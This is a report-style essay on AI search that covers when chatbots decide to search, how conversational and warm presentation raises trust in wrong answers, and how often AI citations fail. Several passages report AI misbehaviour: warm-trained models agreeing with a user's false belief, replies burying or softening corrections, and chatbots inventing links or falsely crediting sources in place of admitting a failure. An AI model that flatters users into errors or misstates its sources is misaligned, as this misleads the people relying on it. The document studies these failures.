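A chatbot normally replies to every query, so it has to decide whether to search the web first. It can answer from memory when the person needed it to look something up, which is the opposite mistake to a search engine showing an unwanted summary.

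Models differ widely in how often they decide that a prompt needs a web search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Claude searched on at least 685 prompts that GPT-5.3-chat answered without searching. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Große Perdekamp and colleagues also found wide variation in how much generative search systems rely on their own knowledge.

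A company's instructions to the model explain some of this. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts it searched on fell from 634 to 478. The reverse swap raised GPT-5.3-chat's number only from 140 to 169. Most of the difference between the two seems to come from the models themselves.

It is harder to say whether GPT-5.3-chat searched too little. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are "quite good" at judging when they can do without a search, because replies written from memory scored higher for factuality, completeness and relevance than replies that used search. But the prompts answered from memory may just have been easier. The comparison doesn't include a direct test, which would rerun those prompts with search forced on.

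It does include the reverse test, with search switched off for prompts where the model had chosen to search. GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, so its few searches were worth making. Claude's score rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. The evidence that Claude sometimes searched unnecessarily is stronger than the evidence that GPT-5.3-chat failed to search when it should have.

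But these scores rate each reply as an answer. For a source-seeking query, the model should search no matter how much it knows, because the person needs a page that exists now and a remembered address may be outdated or wrong. Claude's habits would suit that person better, even if they don't improve its factuality score.

Even when the model searches, it writes its own queries, which may not preserve the original request. Amani and colleagues studied these queries in 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the models' queries had fewer than 15. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok, and later queries could pick up words from the conversation or from earlier results. Cutting a long message down to its topic often improves the search,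 but "find me the original report" and "tell me what the report found" have the same topic, so a short query could easily lose the difference between them.

### How a low error rate can hide a high one

Even if a company knew what everybody wanted, it could still get a misleadingly good result by counting mistakes the wrong way. The numbers in this example are invented.

A search engine receives 1,000 queries, 200 from people who want a source and 800 from people who want an answer. Its classifier correctly labels 90% of each kind.

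| What the person wants | Gets an answer page | Gets a page of links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| An answer | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

If the company checks its 740 answer pages, it finds that only 20, or 2.7%, went to people who wanted a source. The error rate is higher among the people who wanted a source, because there were only 200 of them and 20, or one in ten, got the wrong kind of page.

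The gap widens as source-seeking becomes rarer. With 50 source-seeking queries instead of 200, only 5 of 860 answer pages (0.6%) would be wrong, but one source-seeker in ten would still get the wrong page. A company's error rate on answer pages could therefore fall without any improvement for source-seekers.

The company could also make results worse for people seeking sources while raising the classifier's overall accuracy. The most common mistake in the table is giving links to people who wanted an answer, which happened to 80 people. Suppose the company reduces these mistakes by making the classifier favour answers, so that it is right on 95% of answer-seeking queries but only 80% of source-seeking ones. Total mistakes fall from 100 to 80 and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the number of people who wanted sources and got an answer doubles to 40, or one in five.

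Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on how much trouble each mistake causes. Both mistakes are small nuisances on an ordinary results page. A source-seeker who gets an unwanted summary can usually scroll down to the links, and someone who wanted an answer but got only links has to open one. An unwanted summary is a bigger problem for a source-seeker in a conversational interface, where there is no ranked list underneath. A company would therefore need to report error rates separately for each group and interface, not just a single accuracy figure.

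### When the default decides

Some of what people see has little to do with how the system interprets their query. In late August 2026, Google began showing some AI Overviews at full length on desktop computers. Previously, people had to click "Show more" to read past the beginning. The full-length version also showed an "Ask anything" box, which starts a conversation in AI Mode and had previously appeared only after that click.

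On 28 August, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*, described the change as a test and noted that it pushed the web results much further down. Three days later, Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, found that asking Google to define anything on a desktop brought up the expanded version, while the same searches on a phone still produced the short version. Google hadn't officially announced the change.

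One of the searches that produced the box was "algorithmic", which gives no sign that the person wants to chat. Google may well have judged correctly that they wanted a definition, but it automatically added an invitation to a conversation. The difference between desktop and phone supports the same point, because people presumably don't want a longer definition just because they are sitting at a desk.

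Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages*, reported that in September Google tested links at the bottom of some AI Overviews that looked normal but opened follow-up questions in AI Mode. A person who clicked one might have been trying to reach a website, which is a strong sign of wanting a source. If Google counts these clicks as interest in AI Mode, it will misclassify the people who wanted a website.

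## What changes when the answer comes in an assistant's voice?

Written answers and an assistant's voice are separate changes to search, but search tools often introduce them together, so it's hard to tell which one affects the reader.

To measure the effect of the voice, researchers have to keep the information the same and change only how they present it. Most experiments that do this suggest that people are somewhat worse at spotting mistakes when information is presented as conversation. Many of these experiments used imitation chatbots rather than search engines, which limits what they can show about Google.

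### What makes a reply conversational

DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, catalogued wording that can make software seem human. They point out that all language is fundamentally human, so no answer can completely avoid seeming human. But some wording is much more conversational than the rest.

Suppose someone types "parking fine appeal form" because they want the form from their local council. A conversational reply (made up here) might be: "Parking fines are so frustrating! I can help with that. Try not to worry, because lots of appeals succeed. Take photos of the signs first. Would you like me to draft the letter?" It has five conversational features, and none of them gets the person closer to the form:

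- The acknowledgement ("so frustrating") responds to a feeling that the query didn't mention. It mostly just wastes a line.
- The first person ("I can help") presents the model as the one who knows about appeals, when the reader needs the council's own rules.
- The reassurance ("lots of appeals succeed") is also a factual claim. It could affect whether someone appeals, and it has no source.
- The advice about photos may be good, but the person didn't ask for it, and it pushes any link to the form further down.
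- The invitation leads to another reply instead of to the council's website. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in assistants, treats personal-sounding closing lines as "engagement hooks" if the user only asked a factual question.

These effects are inferences from the wording. The experiments on presentation measured whether people believed an answer, and none involved finding a particular document.

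### The same text in a different format

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this question, reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. In June 2023, they recruited people in the UK to judge short answers to six questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers as Wikipedia entries, another watched recordings of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched videos of Alexa reading them aloud. The final sample was 556 people.

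The content was the same in all three formats. Half of the answers each person saw contained two to four errors, some of which people could spot without knowing anything about the subject. For example, the answer about meeting a wolf recommended making loud noises to avoid being noticed.

People rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. They found the conversational versions more credible, mainly because they marked down flawed answers less when the answers were conversational. A second experiment with 666 people showed the same general pattern, and removing the brand names made no difference.

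Anderl and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that goes with one factor after setting aside what the other factors explain. The effect of format on ratings was 0.11 in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second. Its effect on how well people told accurate answers from flawed ones was small, at 0.03 and 0.02.

The evidence is also stronger for Alexa than for ChatGPT. In both experiments, people who listened to Alexa were worse at telling accurate answers from flawed ones than people who read the encyclopedia. For the text-based ChatGPT, this difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment.

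This chatbot gave the same content as the encyclopedia, so it didn't add praise or offer further help. The main difference was that people saw someone ask a question and then watched the answer appear as if being typed. Anderl and colleagues suggest that this leads people to apply the habits of human conversation, where we normally assume the other person is trying to be truthful. In the first experiment, people rated their feeling of dealing with an intelligent being at an average of 3.72 out of 7 for the chatbot and 2.49 for the encyclopedia. But the study can't establish that this feeling caused the higher ratings.

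If the explanation is right, the effect should be stronger in AI Mode than in an AI Overview, which sits on a results page and looks less like a conversation. But participants in these experiments didn't type their own questions, so real conversations might have a different effect.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people four short health texts in Polish, two true and two false, as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One of the false texts claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. The table gives the average credibility ratings, from 1 to 5.

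| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no significant difference to how credible people found the true texts, but they found the false ones more credible in the chatbot conversation than in the article, and most credible on the forum. Since the forum posts appeared to come from people, trust in AI can't be the whole explanation. The conversational format might explain the results, but the forum page also showed a username that suggested health expertise, and the article had a photograph. Four texts are too few to settle this, especially with a sample that was 80% women and came largely from a university.

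Telling people that AI wrote something seems to have the opposite effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people in the United States text from Google's AI Overviews, presented to some as AI search results and to others as traditional ones. On average, people trusted the same information less when they believed it came from AI. Similarly, when Anderl's participants were asked about sources in general, they rated online encyclopedias the most trustworthy, even though they gave higher ratings to individual answers from ChatGPT and Alexa. So someone can distrust chatbots in general and still believe what one has just told them, and an "AI-generated" label may not cancel out the effect of the format.

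### Adding friendly words

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, changed the wording as well, in a setting much closer to real search. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, including which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each page showed a chatbot's answer, which was correct half the time. People could also open Google with a button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

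Half of the design used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. The warm chatbot's answers were the neutral answers rewritten to begin with "Amazing question!", include emojis and emotional words, and end with an offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one, even though they could check the answer on Google. Whether they checked depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some people checked regardless of the answer, and others trusted the chatbot by default.

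The warm version combined several conversational features, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. People rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, so the study compared two fairly friendly chatbots. The difference between a friendly chatbot and a list of links could be larger.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found a more mixed result with 407 people. It varied the warmth of a chatbot's replies and whether they were tailored to the person's context, then measured how much people's confidence changed. Warmth had no significant effect on average, but with untailored replies, the change in confidence was 7.7 points lower when the chatbot was warm. Confidence differs from agreement with a wrong answer, so this doesn't contradict Yazan and colleagues, but it is a good reason not to assume friendliness always makes people more trusting.

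### Does a warmer model make more mistakes?

The experiments so far controlled what the chatbot told people. In a real product, the model writes the answer, and making its tone warmer might also change the facts it gives.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their meaning. They trained the models on these replies, then asked them questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

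The warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The gap between warm and original models was widest, at 11.9 points, when the user's message expressed sadness.

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations, with direct and emotionally neutral replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

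Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree about the cause. They rebuilt the training data at about ten times the size and trained three small models on it. One version of the data had warm replies, and another kept the original replies. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, or more. Llama's accuracy on common falsehoods fell by 9 points with either version. DeepSeek's accuracy on trivia fell by 14 points with the original replies and only 5 with the warm ones.

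Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage came from training the models on conversations that were very different from the test questions. This seriously challenges the earlier result, at least for small models. But Ibrahim and colleagues used only their three largest models in the cold comparison, and extra training may do less damage to larger models.

Shi and colleagues' own experiments with instructions also make it hard to rule out warmth as a cause of errors. When they told GPT-4o mini to be warm, without any training, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised Llama's maths score from 39% to 65% but halved its score on medical reasoning. Warmth does seem to lower accuracy for some models and tasks, but the 7.4 points are not a sound estimate for a search engine. The models in both studies also answered these questions without looking anything up, and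 having the right web page to work from might prevent many of the errors.

Another of their instructions, to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts, is more promising for search. Of the eight they tried, it gave GPT-4o mini its best trivia score.

### When the query contains a mistake

People sometimes search with a query that assumes something false. A search engine can return a list of links without addressing the mistake, although the linked pages might address it. An assistant has to either correct the person or go along with the mistake, and a friendly tone can make the correction harder.

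Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by adding wrong answers to their questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This led the original models to make more errors, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than theirs. In the paper's example, a user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model's response offers sympathy and then agrees that it is flat.

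*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) is more relevant to source-seeking queries, because the users in its prompts want something to read. In some prompts, a student asks for search terms or study resources related to a false statement, and in others, a professor asks for academic papers. The researchers created the false statements by filling in wrong answers from multiple-choice exams, in the style of "sunspots increase every one hundred years" (the real cycle is about 11 years). They sent the prompts to seven models in five languages.

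Only 65.3% of the replies challenged the false statement. Most models corrected it less often here than when the user directly asked whether it was true, and they were less likely to challenge a statement from a textbook than one from a friend. In 29.4% of the replies, the model mixed the correction with praise or agreement, usually putting the agreement first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies.

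Corrections were also easy to miss. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback. Many corrections were indirect, such as calling a claim "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification".

To see whether readers noticed, the researchers had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate false statements before and after reading a reply. They presented the task as judging the model's suggestions and asked each person to pick three search terms. After an indirect correction, English and German speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only about 29% of the time. An explicit refutation raised this to 46.7% for English speakers and 43.8% for German speakers. But Chinese speakers' ratings changed significantly only after replies that began with agreement and then corrected the statement indirectly.

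Someone who came for search terms would understandably look for those in the reply and skip the rest, and a person looking for papers would probably do the same. These replies came from general-purpose models rather than a search product, so the rates may not apply to AI Mode, and a short AI Overview would have less text in which a reader could miss a correction. But if a search tool corrects a query, a plain sentence at the top seems much more likely to work than a polite qualification halfway down.

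### How conversation can help a search

Conversation is especially useful to people who can't name what they need. Someone who remembers an essay about boiling lobsters but not its title can describe it to an assistant and, if the first suggestion is wrong, add that it was in a food magazine about twenty years ago.

Research on search offers some evidence for this. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which good clarifying questions helped people work out what they wanted to compare and made them more satisfied. Good questions also encouraged people to explore a topic in more depth and improved their search performance, while poor ones got in the way.

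Yazan and colleagues describe other studies that compared whole products. In one, people did 24 tasks with both Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search engine. They performed about equally well with each, but Bing Chat took less effort and left them more satisfied on every task. In another, people who used ChatGPT to choose among several options visited fewer websites than people who used Google, and their choices were no worse.

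These studies can't separate the effect of the assistant's voice from the effects of its summaries or the chance to ask a follow-up question. The summaries probably caused much of the drop in website visits, since they gave people less reason to open a page. Visiting fewer websites also isn't a benefit for someone who wanted one of those pages.

Zheng and colleagues also found a drawback to clarifying questions in an experiment with 180 people. They gave participants everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then tailored its recommendation to the answers. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the stated requirements, for example by suggesting a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

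People who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and spent less time reading the recommendation (55 seconds on average compared with 81). They accepted more of the correct recommendations without changes (76% compared with 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). They were most likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Because the assistant had followed their preference there, they may have assumed it had got everything else right.

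That chat assistant helped with shopping, travel and similar decisions, where people had to check a recommendation against several requirements. Someone looking for an essay can check the result more easily, by opening the page and seeing whether it's the right one. A clarifying question may therefore carry less risk in that kind of search, as long as the reply that follows includes the link.

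## Can the reader still tell where an answer came from?

On a traditional results page, every result shows the name and address of its page, so people can see where information comes from before they read it. With an AI answer, they need the citations to find the page behind a statement and check it.

Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that these citations often fail, and that readers can't notice most of the failures without opening the page.

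### Four ways attribution fails

Three of the examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the study, journalists asked AI assistants about the news and told them to use the journalists' own organisation as a source where possible.

- The answer shows no source. The Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini whether Türkiye is in the EU. Gemini answered without a source and explained that such a widely known fact didn't need a link to NOS.
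- The answer shows the wrong source. Canada's CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini listed the key factors "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC. The link for its first claim went to the American broadcaster NPR.
- The source doesn't support the claim. One AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. A page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.
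- The source is unsuitable for the question. NPR asked Gemini about Chinese exports, and Gemini cited an eBay listing.

Attribution errors are separate from factual mistakes, because an answer can have bad attribution and still be right. Some are easier for a reader to spot than others. A missing link is obvious, and anyone who looks at the addresses can see that CBC isn't among them. A reader can find the Artemis mistake only by reading the cited page. Even then, a reader may not notice that a source is unsuitable, because the page may contain exactly the claim it is cited for.

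### Two tests from 2025

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test that closely resembled a source-seeking query. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. That makes 1,600 queries, the total Search Engine Land reports.

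The chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025), though Perplexity's error rate was 37%. Columbia Journalism Review, which published the test, reported that when the chatbots couldn't find an article, they usually guessed instead of saying so. Some invented links. Others cited copies of an article on other websites, which have the right text but don't help someone who needs the original source. The premium chatbots gave more confidently incorrect answers than the free ones. Even a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citations.

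The EBU and BBC study was larger and covered ordinary questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 replies and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems, including unsupported claims, missing links and false attributions, were the most common, appearing in 31% of replies.

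Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its replies, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its replies. In 54%, it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or unverifiable, such as crediting a broadcaster by name and then linking to somebody else. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of its replies.

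The instruction to use a particular broadcaster may have caused some of these false attributions. EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini responded to it by naming the broadcaster without linking to its pages. People who don't name a source might see fewer false attributions. But anyone who asks for CBC's reporting probably wants to reach CBC, so the result is still a bad sign for queries that seek a particular source.

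The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, and the share of the replies it collected that had a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. But it also switched from paid to free versions of three of the four assistants, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 2026 audits are more recent, but they used different questions and different ways of judging the answers, so they can't show whether the improvement continued.

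### How much of an AI Overview do its sources support?

Xu and colleagues recorded which queries produced an AI Overview and also checked the Overviews' claims against the pages they cited. They downloaded those pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to make the comparison in two steps.

First, the model split each AI Overview into single factual claims and rewrote them so each made sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. This gave 98,020 claims, or about 13 per AI Overview. The model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the AI Overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

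| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree about it | 1.4% |

Xu and colleagues count omitted, incorrect and ambiguous claims as unsupported. Together these make up 11.0% of claims, or between one and two in an average AI Overview. Omission was the most common fault. For example, one AI Overview claimed that AXS had tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival, but none of its sources mentioned AXS. The claim could still be true, but a reader couldn't confirm it from those sources.

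The unsupported claims were spread unevenly. About 42% of the AI Overviews had support for every claim, while 2.7% had support for fewer than half. Health answers had the highest rate of support, at almost 95% of their claims.

To test the labels, two people judged 100 claims themselves, 20 from each category. They agreed with the model on 98, and its labels for the other two were too lenient. The sample is small, but it suggests that the labels weren't too harsh. The step that extracted the claims missed about one fact in six.

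Some of the 11% is probably due to the method. Xu and colleagues didn't download social media posts or YouTube videos, so a claim that came from one would look unsupported. If those posts and videos supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts caused a similar problem, because they had often changed by the time the crawler reached the page.

The rate may also overstate how often a reader would find a claim by opening the link beside it. A claim counted as supported if any of the cited pages contained it, and a typical AI Overview cited eight.

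Xu and colleagues also compared the citations with the ordinary results for the same query. On average, 29.8% of the websites cited in an AI Overview didn't appear on the first page of results. Query fan-out probably explains much of this, since the model can draw on pages from searches that the user never typed. These websites had slightly higher credibility scores than the rest, but a reader who finds a bad citation can't count on finding the real source by scrolling down.

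### Is it the right kind of source?

A page can support a claim and still be a poor source for it. To measure this, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose communities on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance, where a good answer takes expertise and companies have a commercial reason to influence people. Ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, then answered every question.

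The researchers paired each citing sentence with the page it cited, and could evaluate 761,495 of these pairs. They used GPT-4o mini to classify the questions and pages and to compare each sentence with its source. Each citation got a score from 1 to 5 on three tests, with 1 or 2 counting as a failure:

- Does the page's purpose fit the question? A page that promotes a product fails if the question asks for a fact. Only 5.1% of citations failed this test.
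- Is this type of source credible on this subject? A personal blog might be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Here 27.1% failed.
- Does the page support the sentence? The failure rate was 30.6%, and in most of these cases the page didn't support the sentence at all.

The purpose test had a low failure rate mainly because most of the cited pages were meant to inform people. The test also assumes that the person wants an answer, but someone looking for a source could want a promotional page, such as a manufacturer's brochure.

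Some of the gap between the 30.6% and the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues found for AI Overviews must come from the products and the questions, as the Stack Exchange communities were chosen for being difficult. The two studies also counted different things. If a sentence has three citations and only one of the pages supports it, Xu and colleagues would count one supported claim, while Seo and colleagues would count two failed citations. The lower figure is better for judging whether an answer has support somewhere, and the higher one is closer to what a person finds when they click a link to check it.

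Models that did well on one test often did badly on another. GPT-5 used an unsuitable type of source for only 8.0% of its citations, but 42.3% failed the support test. For Claude Haiku, 30.1% of citations failed the suitability test and only 12.3% failed the support test. Two models from the same company usually had similar results, so Seo and colleagues think the search system behind a model influences which sources it cites more than the model's ability does. But the comparison included only five companies, so it's hard to separate the effect of the search system from other differences between the companies.

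The three kinds of failure were also independent of each other, since the share of citations that failed all three tests (0.42%) matched the product of the separate rates (0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271). Another 44% failed exactly one test. So a company that only checks whether its citations support the text would miss most of the unsuitable sources.

Seo and colleagues also report that between 71% and 96% of replies, depending on the model, contained at least one failed citation. The more citations a reply has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. Claude Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per reply, and although only 13.1% of them failed the support test, 62.9% of its replies had at least one that did. The failure rate per citation is a better guide to how much a reader should trust any one link.

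Little of this is visible in the answer itself. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but their sources differed. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation passed the support test. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed the test.

Even a well-chosen source doesn't help the reader if the link is dead. For a question about climate projections, one model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, which would have been an ideal source if the government hadn't shut down the website months earlier. Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to pages that no longer existed or couldn't be reached, and the rate was above 14% for both of Google's models.

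The researchers describe their failure rates as lower bounds because they could download only about 58% of the cited pages, and many of the missing ones were forums, which are more likely to be unsuitable. That argument works for suitability, but it's less clear why forum pages would also fail the support test more often.

### Citations to AI-written pages

Some of the pages that AI tools cite were written by AI. These pages can be accurate, but they may not show where their information came from. If they don't, a reader who follows the citation is no closer to the original source.

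*Synthetic Sources?* measured how common this is with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers typed each one into the web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected the links. Of the 2,848 replies, 8.8% had no citations. The rest cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them.

Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classified about 16% of the pages as AI-written. The share was highest for questions about the environment. Nearly all of the pages it flagged were on websites outside the 25 that the tools cited most, so blocking a few well-known sites wouldn't remove many of them.

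The true share may be higher. Pangram correctly classified all 200 human-written texts in a test but missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. The 31% miss rate is accurate only if AI wrote all 105.

This audit and the EBU and BBC study tested the same four assistants, though at different times and with different questions.

| Assistant | News replies with significant sourcing problems | Cited pages classified as AI-written |
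|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 7.3% |
| Copilot | 15% | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 72% | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 9.4% |

Copilot tied for the best sourcing result but cited by far the largest share of AI-written pages. This fits the finding that the different kinds of citation failure don't tend to occur together. It also makes the assistants hard to rank by how well they cite sources, because the order depends on the measure.

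### Links raise trust even when they are wrong

Citation failures would matter less if people noticed them and trusted the answer less. To test this, Li and Aral's experiment on AI search randomly assigned some participants to see AI answers with reference links and others to see answers without them. Among those who got links, they also varied whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or made up.

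Links made people trust the answers more and be more willing to share them with a friend. It made no difference whether the links were valid. People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results, but apparently this didn't help them tell good links from bad ones.

This is an average across nine searches about public issues. The increase in trust was statistically significant for only three of them individually: whether AI will replace jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and government policy on inflation. The effect was also larger among people with less education. The experiment didn't cover everyday searches such as shopping or home repairs.

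Still, it suggests that a bad link can be worse than no link. A wrong link makes the answer more convincing without supporting it, while someone who sees no source at least knows that it's missing. Seo and colleagues point out that people rarely check the cited pages, which makes the problem worse.

Li and Aral also highlighted parts of the text in colour to show how confident the model was. This lowered trust, even when some of the highlighting marked high confidence. Explaining how AI search works had no effect on average. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has more reason to add links than to show where the model is unsure.

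### Are the sources better than the links below them?

Google can reply that its AI Overviews cite better sources than the ordinary results page does, and Xu and colleagues found some support for this. They used existing credibility scores for news and other websites, which combine several expert and public ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.00, for example, and Facebook 0.41. The websites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results.

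Much of the gap probably comes from social media and video sites, which made up half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations. AI Overviews also did better on two of three other credibility measures and slightly worse on the third, though that last difference wasn't statistically significant.

The sources in AI Overviews were more credible than the first page of links as a whole, but not more credible than the links near the top, which people are most likely to open. For the same queries, the first link had an average credibility score of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the AI Overview's sources. The first three links were also slightly more credible than the AI Overview's sources, and the first five were about equal.

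The scores are also less useful for source-seeking queries. They cover only about 60% of the citations and half of the first-page links, and many official sites, such as the National Football League's nfl.com, have no score. Someone looking for the league's own rules needs that site rather than a highly rated newspaper.

Google is also making its links more prominent. On 15 October 2026, it announced changes that *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) summarises as clearer links and context about sources. According to *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026), AI Overviews and AI Mode will show more links within the text, place them higher up and explain why a link is important. Links at the end of an answer will get thumbnails and a more clickable design. *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that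 some of the changes apply to only one of the two products.

More links should reduce the number of statements without a source, and putting them beside the text should make checking easier. The added context might help people spot an unsuitable source, if it describes the source accurately and doesn't just recommend it. These changes don't fix citations to pages that don't support the claim. If Li and Aral's result applies here, the extra links will also make people trust the answers more, including those with bad citations.

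For some searches, Google is testing a separate section at the top of AI Mode responses with links to official websites. This change could help people looking for sources the most. Someone searching for a parking appeal form could go straight to the council's site instead of looking for the link inside a written answer.

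## How do people react when an assistant replaces the results page?

People open fewer websites when an AI Overview appears, but they seem about equally satisfied with their searches whether Google shows one or not. They react much more strongly when AI Mode replaces the results page. In experiments that sent every search to AI Mode, people rated Google lower, and some went to a fair amount of trouble to get the links back.

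AI Mode also has more than a billion monthly users, which seems hard to reconcile with those ratings. Part of the explanation is that people in the experiments couldn't choose when to use it, while Google's figure includes people who use it only for the searches it suits.

### What happened when researchers hid AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a field experiment that changed what people saw during their everyday searches. They built a Chrome extension that recorded browsing and could alter Google's results page as it loaded.

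The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension also checked their last 20 days of browsing for at least 10 visits to Google, 25 different websites and 10 active days, to exclude people who used their computers mainly for paid surveys.

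Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 made it into the final sample. That was fewer than the 1,500 or so in the preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026:

- 396 people saw Google as usual, including any AI Overviews.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed them and moved the other results up to fill the space.
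- 295 people got AI Mode every time they searched.

Agarwal and Sen published a draft in April and revised it in June, which changed most of the figures slightly. The table gives the revised figures, as PPC Land reports them, for searches where Google would normally show an AI Overview. Those searches made up about 41% of the total in the first two groups.

| | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
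|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 73% | 54% |

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. Both are relative changes, and the rise in zero-click searches equals 19 percentage points. Clicks on adverts didn't change measurably.

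For searches that wouldn't have produced an AI Overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups clicked about equally often. This makes it much more likely that the AI Overviews caused the difference. A second stage of the experiment, described in Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, does too. About 60% of participants kept the extension after the two weeks, and the researchers then swapped the first two groups. People again clicked more when the extension hid the AI Overviews.

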